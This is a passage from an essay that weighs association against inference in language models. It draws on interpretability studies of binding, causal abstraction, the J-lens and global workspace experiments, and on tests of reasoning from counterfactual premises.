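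- First text: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Second text: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers ran the model on the second text and copied the model's activity at the last word. They then inserted that activity into a run on the first text, just before the model retrieved the answer.

| What the copied activity contains | Answer to the first text |
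|---|---|
| A position (the second pair) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

All three mechanisms mattered. In lists of 20, position almost fully controlled the answer for the first and last groups, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers there were items near the right position, as if the position signal were only approximate. The name and the pointer gave sharper signals. A simple formula adds the three together, with position as a bell curve that widens towards the middle of the list. It matched the probabilities that a small Gemma model gave to the possible answers with a score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all answers as equally likely.

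Looking up what goes with "Ann" is the mechanism closest to ordinary association, since one member of a pair brings back the other, although the pair existed only in that text. Looking up the second pair is much less like association, because "second" is unrelated in meaning to jam.

People and things usually have several properties, so a model has to track the relation as well as the person or thing. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by the birthplace and home of another man, Jose. They found that activity at the city names in Llama 3 8B varied along two main directions, one corresponding to the person and the other to the relation, so the cities formed a grid like the cells of a spreadsheet.

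The model also used this grid. Dai and colleagues gave it an example (Sean to Perm) and asked it to give the matching answer for Jose, whose home was Berlin. When they gradually moved the activity for "Berlin" across the grid, the model favoured Berlin as the answer only while that activity stayed near the cell for Jose's home. Disturbing activity along these two directions sharply reduced accuracy, but disturbing it along random directions made little difference.

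### Following a chain of variables

Inference requires more than retrieving a stored pair. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied a task that requires several lookups in a row. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on half a million 17-line programs. Each line but the last sets a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the last asks for the value of one letter. For example, a program might include b = 8, q = b and z = q, then ask for z. The answer, 8, is three steps away, and the other lines form chains that lead elsewhere. The letters' values change from program to program, so learning a fixed link between a letter and a digit would not help.

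The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit and got about 12% right, close to chance. Then its accuracy jumped to 56% as it relied on the digit in the first or second line, which is often correct because long chains tend to start there. Much later its accuracy jumped again, and it ended at over 99.9% on programs it hadn't seen.

To find out how, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied the resulting activity into the original run, one position and layer at a time. In programs where the early-line shortcut fails, the digit moved along the chain from "8" to the "b" in the next line and then to "q", reaching later steps in later layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the network hadn't learned an entirely separate mechanism for each. The letter and its value occupied different parts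 of the activity at each position. Swapping only the part for the digit changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part for the letter did so in 87%.

This is a memory that the network writes and reads without changing its weights, and it is built from the same kind of units and connections as a plain association. It is also a good example of a general operation, at least for chains of up to four steps, the longest the researchers tested.

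The network kept its shortcut, though. When the answer was on the first line, it still mostly copied that digit straight to the end, and it relied on following the chain only where the shortcut would give the wrong answer. So even a network with near-perfect accuracy can reach some answers without using the bindings.

### Roles or familiar words

Wu and colleagues trained a small network on one task, whereas Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for binding in Llama 3 70B, which had learned from ordinary text. They used a puzzle like one psychologists have given to seven-month-old infants. The model sees two sequences that follow the same pattern, such as "cat pen cat" and "sun box sun", then has to complete "key hat". The answer is "key" if the pattern is ABA and "hat" if it is ABB. The researchers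 picked the words at random, so associations between them don't help. The model got 95% right.

Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. Heads in middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Heads in later layers then retrieve the word that fills that role in the unfinished sequence. To separate the role from the word, the researchers used pairs of examples that ended in the same word, which was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying activity from one example to the other changed the model's answer to fit the pattern of the example it came from. When they switched off the most important heads in any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, but they had to switch off almost all the less important heads to get the same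 effect.

The roles weren't perfectly abstract, because the activity in the first two groups still carried some information about which words filled the roles. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models, like people, reason better about some contents than others.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that a network can complete such patterns without having roles. They trained networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle while varying the training data. In some versions, a word could appear as either A or B. In others, some or all words had a fixed role, so a network could succeed by learning which words go with which role.

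To test whether a network used abstract roles, the researchers estimated the average difference between its activity for ABA and ABB, then added or subtracted that difference while the network worked on new words. The "switch rate" in the table is the share of puzzles for which the network's answer changed to the one the opposite pattern required.

| Training data | Switch rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | About 0% |
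| 100,000 or more different examples | 100% |
| No word tied to one role | 98% |
| Every word tied to one role | About 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, ten patterns | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 words or more | Close to 100% |

The networks trained on 200 examples also failed ordinary tests, so their low rate isn't surprising. The third and fourth rows are more interesting, because both kinds of network were almost perfectly accurate on new puzzles like those in training but differed when the researchers reversed the roles, so that words which had always been A became B. With a vocabulary of 100, networks that had learned which words go with which role failed this reversed test, while those trained without such ties did well. With a vocabulary of 10,000, networks passed even if every word had been tied to one role. A large vocabulary seems to make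 the abstract pattern easier to learn than thousands of separate facts about words.

This is probably the clearest evidence that association and binding are different things a network can do. The networks had the same architecture and learning rule, so all of them were implemented associatively and learned associatively. But some linked words to roles permanently, while others reassigned them in each puzzle.

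The experiment also bears on Chalmers's question about systematicity, which is whether a system of the right kind would still develop structured thought under other conditions. Li and Webb's results suggest that varied experience matters more than built-in structure. Changing the parts of the transformer that seem best suited to symbols made little difference, and even an MLP with no attention reached a rate of 100%. The MLP's input was a sequence of five tokens, each with its own place, so it might not manage a long text. The small transformers shared only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama, which shows that a rule can be applied to new fillers in more than one way.

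### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that binding can be surprisingly limited. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." From the model's activity as it processed one character's description, they could work out both that character's trait and the previous character's. The two traits occupied separate "slots", or largely independent directions in that activity.

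The model used the second slot only for some questions. When the researchers changed what it held about Alice at Bob's position, the change affected the model's answers about who came after Alice and whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. It had almost no effect on answers about whether anyone was tall or what the tall person was called, even though the slot held that information. Researchers who find a person's trait in a model's activity therefore can't assume that it plays a part in the model's answers.

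This limitation led Bogdan and Lindsey to a simple example that many models misunderstood: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." To follow it, a model has to connect both people to the single word "food" in different ways. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who did what, and several much larger open models often made mistakes. Almost all the models did well when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets the model attach each fact to a different name. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models tested, usually understood the difficult version. Nobody has yet shown whether these two models hold two bindings at one position or spread them over neighbouring ones.

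The failures are a good reason not to infer full systematicity from success on easier sentences. A speaker who understands "Alice prepares food and Bob consumes food" but not the shorter version has the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said human thought doesn't have. The gap narrows in stronger models, which suggests it isn't a fixed limit of neural networks.

*Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, raises a related doubt. In its example, a model is given the information that the table is small and orange and the phone is green and big, and has to give the phone's colour. A few attention heads in the upper layers, which were both necessary and sufficient for the task, retrieved the colour directly when the question called for it, without the model ever building a single representation of a big green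 phone. This is still binding in the sense that matters for Audrey and Max, because the heads have to retrieve the phone's colour and not the table's. But it requires less than perceiving or thinking of an object as a whole.

### Association with better addresses?

A critic can accept all these results and still describe the apparent binding as association with a better addressing system. Smolensky's grid is a set of Hebbian connections. Attention compares patterns by similarity and returns what is stored with the best match, as an associative memory does. Tags and positions are, on this view, just more things to associate.

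As a description of the mechanism, this is largely correct, and it supports the reply that associative parts can carry out more than association. But it doesn't follow that the model merely associates. According to the associationism that Kant and Fodor attacked, an associative link adds no structure to the concepts it connects. A link between Audrey and a role does add structure, because it represents Audrey as the one who did the wrong. If a critic still calls this association, the word now includes the structure that critics of associationism said was missing, so "only association" is no longer an objection.

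The two descriptions also make different predictions if the critic means association in the traditional sense. A link formed by repeated pairing should be hard to reverse at once and favour familiar combinations. Feng and Steinhardt reversed pairs with one intervention, and networks with true roles passed Li and Webb's reversed test on the first attempt.

But defenders can also claim too much for binding. A filing cabinet keeps Audrey's record apart from Max's without inferring anything, and a model that answers "tea" after reading that Tim loves tea has only looked up the answer. Binding makes inference possible, because rules such as modus ponens apply to whatever fills their roles, but the system must also use the fillers in a way that depends on those roles. Wu and colleagues' network comes closer to inference because it uses the result of one lookup as the address for the next. It derives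 that z is 8 from three statements, none of which directly connects z with 8.

### Binding errors in people and models

Binding in language models is approximate. Tags and positions blur, and some information about the contents leaks into the roles. Smolensky's critics might reply that real symbols don't blur, so this isn't genuine binding.

People would sometimes fail that standard too. In experiments that Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published in 1982, people who glimpsed several coloured letters while attending to something else often matched a colour with the wrong letter. Fernanda Ferreira reported in 2003 that listeners sometimes mix up the roles in a plain sentence, such as naming the dog as the biter after hearing "the dog was bitten by the man". *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* cites estimates that human working memory holds only about three to nine objects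 at a time. Griffiths and colleagues report that in tests of combining rules, neural networks trained on many related tasks match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do, because people often rely on rules of thumb.

So occasional errors don't show that a system lacks binding. The kind of error is more informative. Someone who reads that a man bit a dog and takes the dog for the biter has let a familiar association override the roles in the sentence, which is evidence of association on that occasion. A model that answers with the neighbour of the right item in a long list has used the item's position, but imprecisely. That mistake would be hard to explain unless the model were binding by position.

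The accuracy a system needs depends on what it does with its bindings. If each lookup is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of four steps is right only 81% of the time and a chain of ten only 60%. Long chains of reasoning with approximate binding therefore need some way to check or refresh the bindings. Both models and people can do this by writing things down. Bogdan and Lindsey note that a model which reasons in writing will often split the sentence about Alice and Bob into separate sentences, such as "Alice prepares food". Each sentence then has its own word for "food" to carry the binding.

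## Counterfactual sensitivity

Someone who concludes from the snow that the shop will close would not have concluded that on a dry day. The best evidence of what a conclusion depends on is often what the reasoner would have concluded in other circumstances. But "counterfactual sensitivity" can mean at least three things, and an experiment may show one when the argument about association requires another.

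### Three properties with one name

A system has internal sensitivity if changing a step inside it would change its answer. It has premise sensitivity if changing the stated premises would change its answer in the appropriate way. It is capable of suppositional reasoning if it can work out what follows from premises it has learned are false. Mathematicians do this when they assume that √2 is a fraction in order to prove that it isn't.

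Here is how the three apply to the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has:

| Property | Test | Something that passes a similar test without inferring |
|---|---|---|
| Internal sensitivity | Replace "spider" with "ant" inside the model | A row of dominoes, which stops if someone removes one |
| Premise sensitivity | Ask about the animal that makes honey instead | A person who answers "salt" with "pepper" and "bread" with "butter" |
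| Suppositional reasoning | Ask the model to suppose that ants spin webs | A system that has memorised the answer to that particular supposition |

Premise sensitivity requires appropriate changes in the answer, not just any change, since the person who answers "bread" with "butter" also gives a new answer to a new word. An inference should stay the same when the change to the premises is irrelevant. It should change when someone withdraws a conditional and leaves the facts alone, which is how the two networks differed in the snowy day example.

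A system can respond differently to different inputs without being able to suppose something false. A pocket calculator, for example, gives different sums for different numbers but cannot suppose that 2 + 2 = 5.

### Putnam's rock

The reply to the "mere association" objection is that a network of simple connections can implement inference. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that claims of this kind are too easy to satisfy. According to his theorem, quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), every ordinary open system, such as a rock, goes through the steps of every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle made a similar claim about any program and any sufficiently complex object.

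Suppose the automaton alternates between state A and state B. A rock's atoms are never arranged in exactly the same way twice, so over four seconds the rock passes through four different physical states, r₁ to r₄. Anyone can define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", and the rock then goes through A, B, A, B. With other labels, the same rock could go from the premises "it is snowing, and if it snows the shop closes" to the conclusion "the shop will close".

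Chalmers answered in 1996 that such labels describe only what actually occurred. To implement an automaton, a system must also be one that would have made the right transitions from states it never reached, and nothing guarantees that the rock would have done so.

Chalmers also saw that this condition is too weak on its own. An object could meet it for any automaton without inputs if it had a clock, so that it never repeated a state, and a dial that selected its starting state. Someone could label in advance the sequence that follows from each dial setting to match the automaton. So Chalmers also required that the automaton's state divide into parts, that each part correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that these physical parts respond to inputs and to one another as the automaton specifies.

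The 81-unit network for modus ponens passes the test of counterfactual sensitivity because an engineer can change the conditional without changing the fact, which nobody can do with a rock.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they say a network carries out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings, and offers a theory to prevent them. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network correctly if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding parts of the network.

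Suppose the proposed algorithm finds an animal and then looks up how many legs it has. A researcher can test it in four steps:

1. Run the network on a sentence about the animal that spins webs, which should give "8".
2. Run it on a sentence about the animal that makes honey, which should give "6".
3. Copy the activity that supposedly represents the animal from the honey sentence into the web sentence.
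4. Check whether the network now answers "6", as the algorithm predicts.

The score is the share of such pairs for which the prediction is right. But the researcher also needs a map to identify which aspect of the network's activity represents the animal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

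The main assumption is that different inputs produce different patterns of activity in the network. A sufficiently powerful map can then identify the input from its pattern and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. It can also select the activity that will produce the required output, so the map does the computing, much as Putnam's labels did for the rock.

They also showed this in practice. In one task, a model has to complete a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". Given a powerful enough map, language models with random weights scored 100% as implementations of an algorithm for this task, though they had learned nothing. The smallest trained models in the study also matched the algorithm, though they couldn't do the task either.

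*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had mostly presumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would rule out the claim that even a rock implements any computation. The new theorem shows that these requirements are not enough if any translation between network and algorithm is allowed. A network can then pass every counterfactual test because of how it is translated.

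Sutter and colleagues find that the problem disappears if researchers allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. But networks seem to encode some information in ways that a linear map would miss, and there is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow. They also found that as training went on, the map a model needed for a perfect score became simpler. This suggests that a match is better evidence when the map is simple, and better still when the researchers fixed the map before the test and didn't fit it to the answers they wanted.

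### The words a model is ready to say

A large study from Anthropic meets both conditions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, this method finds the direction in the model's activity that makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later in the text.

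To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

J = average of (∂ final activity / ∂ activity at this layer)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activity at the layer, and W is the model's table for turning final activity into a score for each word. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average removes the effect of how one sentence uses a concept, leaving the model's general tendency to say the word.

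The lens outputs a ranked list of words. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the website Hugging Face, applies it to Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B as the model processes text about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" is the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, and "legs" and "claws" follow in layer 25.

The J-space is everything that can be built by adding a small number of these word directions, usually at most 25, in positive amounts. Despite its name, it isn't a separate place in the network. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and its contents make sense only in the layers from a little over a third of the way through the model to just before the end.

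Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists find in the brain. On that theory, most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. The comparison is about what the J-space does, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

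### From eight legs to six

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's activity and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6".

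They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time picking a random replacement from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activity, they also constructed representations of the middle terms without the lens. They averaged the model's activity over sentences that hinted at the same thing in different ways and asked different questions about it. Then they split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The results for 90 questions were:

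| What the researchers swapped | Answer matched the replacement |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separate representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The J-space part typically made up only 10% to 15% of the representation, measured by variance, but it had most of the effect.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the middle term took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the swap to "ant" worked because the direction for "ant" already contained a little of "6", it should start to work at the same depth as replacing "8" with "6". So the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number.

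Nanda considers a subtler version of this worry in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited. Perhaps "France" and "Paris" are both built from a general Frenchness. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could then add Frenchness from "champagne" to "capital" from the question and arrive at Paris without taking a second step. That would be close to Hume's association by resemblance.

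Nanda thinks this unlikely for Claude, because swapping the middle term worked better than swapping the answer in the layers between them. But when Nanda and two colleagues repeated the two-hop test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that their facts were too easy and included too many closely related pairs like France and Paris. Tests with poetry and arithmetic also failed to replicate, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because of a mistake in the set-up. A test with several languages did replicate. The evidence for a separate middle step is therefore good for the Claude models, but a correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show that a model took one.

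### What two stored links would do

Suppose the model has only stored links. "Spins webs" activates "spider", "spider" activates "8", and "ant" activates "6". If someone replaces "spider" with "ant", activity will follow the link from "ant" and the answer will be "6", so a purely associative chain predicts what the researchers found.

This is a serious problem for anyone who presents the swap as proof of reasoning, and it applies equally to replacing Texas with California in the Dallas experiment. Adding more questions doesn't help, because the model could answer each one by following a chain of stored links.

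The swap rules out some simpler explanations, such as that the model had just memorised "8" as the end of that sentence, or that "spider" was a by-product of reading about webs and had no effect on the answer. It shows internal sensitivity, without which a system couldn't be reasoning through the middle term. But it doesn't show that the model gets from "spider" to "8" because of how the premises bear on the conclusion.

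Such a chain could explain the rhyming experiment more easily than some of the others. Given "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" ready at the start of the next line, and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". Changing the rhyme also changed the word before it, so the model had planned the rhyme. But "morning light" is a familiar phrase, and a link between the two words could have supplied "morning".

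In another experiment, the model had to choose between A and B. It read a list of past choices ending in A and a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, then had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed "repeat" or "switch" accordingly, and exchanging them reversed the final choice in both directions. "Switch" leads to B only because the last choice was A, so the model has to combine the strategy with a fact from the text. A good check would be to end the list in B, where installing "switch" should produce A.

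Arithmetic also requires more than links between pairs of numbers. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top at successively later layers, and separate interventions confirmed that each number mattered at those layers. The model may well have memorized that 4 + 17 is 21, as people memorize 7 × 8, but that doesn't explain why it added those two numbers before doubling. Without the brackets, the answer is 45, and 34 (17 × 2) should appear first. Moving the brackets would test whether the steps depend on the form of the expression and not just on its numbers.

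### One swap, many questions

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a single swap would work for different questions. They replaced "France" with "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the model answered "Yuan" when asked about the currency. It argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

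The results were less consistent in the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised that to 101 (53%). Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may do small sums outside the J-space, or represent small numbers in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

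Even so, a single chain can't explain the successes, because "France" leads to "Paris" in one sentence and to "Europe" in another. The questions about France share one representation, as the sentences about John do for Evans's speaker who has a state for each word. But this doesn't require a general operation. For four countries and four questions, 16 stored links would be enough if each fired only when both its country and its question were active. "Texas" and "say a capital" combined in much the same way.

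A stronger test would swap in an invented country that the model had only just read about, so that training could not have left any associations with it. This is awkward to do with the lens because its basic form has directions only for single tokens, and an invented name would usually take several. The paper describes ways to extend the lens to longer words and phrases.

In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some of the model's representations are unusually easy to report and reuse. But they say these representations could still influence the rest of the model through many independent mechanisms, and they find the evidence for a unified workspace suggestive but not yet conclusive. If they are right, the J-space could be partly a collection of separate links that start from similar places.

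### Tasks that use the J-space and tasks that don't

The most surprising experiment used passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a question about the passage:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
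| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the first four kinds of answer almost every time and had little effect on the last two, even though "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. The researchers made the swap only at the positions of the question, so the unaltered passage remained available for every task.

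This is hard to explain with a simple theory of association, in which an active concept activates everything linked to it, whatever the task. A more sophisticated theory can explain it. Animals can learn that food follows a tone only when a light comes first, which psychologists call occasion setting, and a question might similarly determine which of a model's links operate.

A related experiment relied on the fact that models track how many characters a line contains and use this count to place line breaks. No numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a text, but they did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line, which the model gave as 46. When the researchers swapped all numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the answer became 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same place.

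The researchers also asked for the first letter of the line's length, spelled out as a word. The answer changed from "F" to "S", as it should when the length changes from forty-six to sixty-something. Text must rarely ask for this, so training probably never chained these two abilities together. Each step may rest on stored associations, but the question determined how they combined.

 Each step may rest on stored links, but the question determined how they fitted together.

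The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, suggested further tests. Their paper *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes one in which the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one.

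When told not to give an answer, the model apparently has to represent that answer in order to avoid it. A link from "France" to saying "France" would make the model more likely to say it. An inhibitory link could suppress the word, but something would have to switch that link on only when the instruction called for it. Avoiding the answer is therefore some evidence that the model is sensitive to a word like "not", which mere associations are supposed not to be.

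Finally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers, sparing any word that the model was likely to say next. With the widest range, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less. They also tried a set of 14 tasks, including these:

| Hardly affected | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
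|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |

The model's performance on school mathematics problems declined much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Once the model has written "21", it presumably doesn't need to hold that number in the J-space.

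### Whether flexible processing is inference

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic" and those that depend on the J-space "flexible". This distinction doesn't match the one between association and inference.

Much of what depends on the J-space looks like association. Going from Spanish to García Márquez requires only a stored link, as does answering many trivia questions. Dehaene and Naccache report an even clearer case of association, based on conditioning. The model sees sequences with an arbitrary pairing, in which "river" always comes last if "violin" came first. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting "river" when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. The J-space seems to matter here because the model has to keep information available across the intervening words.

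Conversely, automatic processes can follow general rules. To continue a passage in Spanish, a model has to make verbs agree with their subjects in sentences nobody has written before. People may also draw some inferences automatically, as the students seemed to do when a masked number completed a modus ponens.

The line between automatic and flexible is also partly a matter of definition. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined for a language model as independent of the J-space, but they admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. Their results are better read as evidence about which information a model can access for whatever use the prompt requires. Inference often needs such access, and so does saying the first thing that comes to mind.

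Even more important here, the lens only lists active words. It doesn't show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" fit together, just as it wouldn't show who wronged whom. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model organises these concepts into relations and roles, but they haven't shown it. They also can't make sense of some readouts and don't know what determines which information enters the J-space.

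Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, calling the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They find it suggestive that J-space activity is "spiky", with a few directions strongly active and most inactive, as one would expect of a network that imitates discrete symbols. But a list of separate labels would look spiky too, and symbols are useful for inference only if they combine. Dehaene and Naccache also point out differences from the brain, such as the absence of loops that sustain activity by themselves. The J-space seemed at first to hold about 25 concepts, compared with three or four in human working memory, but later tests with unrelated words put the number at about six. Whether this amounts to consciousness is a separate question from whether the model infers.

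### Premises that contradict training

Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside a model overwrites one of the model's own intermediate results, which is different from asking it to suppose something. Someone who supposes that ants spin webs still knows that they don't, and has to keep the supposition separate from that knowledge. They should say that the web-spinner has six legs under the supposition and eight once it ends.

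Counterfactual premises are useful because stored links lead to the wrong answer. But a model may reject such a premise, as it might a claim that Texas had moved its capital. In one of their control conditions, Gurnee and colleagues began Sonnet 4.5's answer with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city. In these and similar cases, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and it argued for the error only 3% of the time. So researchers have to make clear when they want the model to suppose something is true.

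In 1988 Maria Dias and Paul Harris gave young children problems such as "All cats bark. Rex is a cat. Does Rex bark?" The children reasoned from the false premise much more often when the experimenters presented it as make-believe.

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks with one rule changed. One task was addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 is 82, not 81. Others used a chessboard on which the knights and bishops had swapped places, and logic problems whose premises contradicted common sense. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rule. The models usually did better than chance, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions.

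This suggests that those models relied partly on procedures tied to familiar conditions. It doesn't show that they had no general ability, since most people are also slower and less accurate in base 9. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

People have trouble with unbelievable conclusions even when the rules are ordinary. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They accepted 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so their knowledge of the world interfered with their logic without replacing it. A fair test of a model should also compare how often it accepts valid and invalid arguments when both have unbelievable conclusions.

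It should also use suppositions whose consequences can't be found by repeating something in the question:

| Supposition | Legs on the web-spinner, from stored links | From the animal or number just mentioned | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants spin webs, and spiders don't. | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Crabs have twelve legs. | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Spiders have as many legs as a cat and an ant together. | 8 | 4 or 6 | 10 |

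The last row is the most informative because neither a stored fact about spiders nor a number linked to one of the other animals gives 10. To answer 10, the model has to set aside the stored fact about spiders, retrieve the numbers for cats and ants, and combine them as the supposition requires.

The leading chatbots can answer short suppositions like these correctly, but an intervention could show how the model reached its answer. If researchers replaced "cat" with "bee" inside the model, the answer should change from 10 to 12. Merely having learned "spider" and "8" together, or picking up a nearby number, would not explain either answer.
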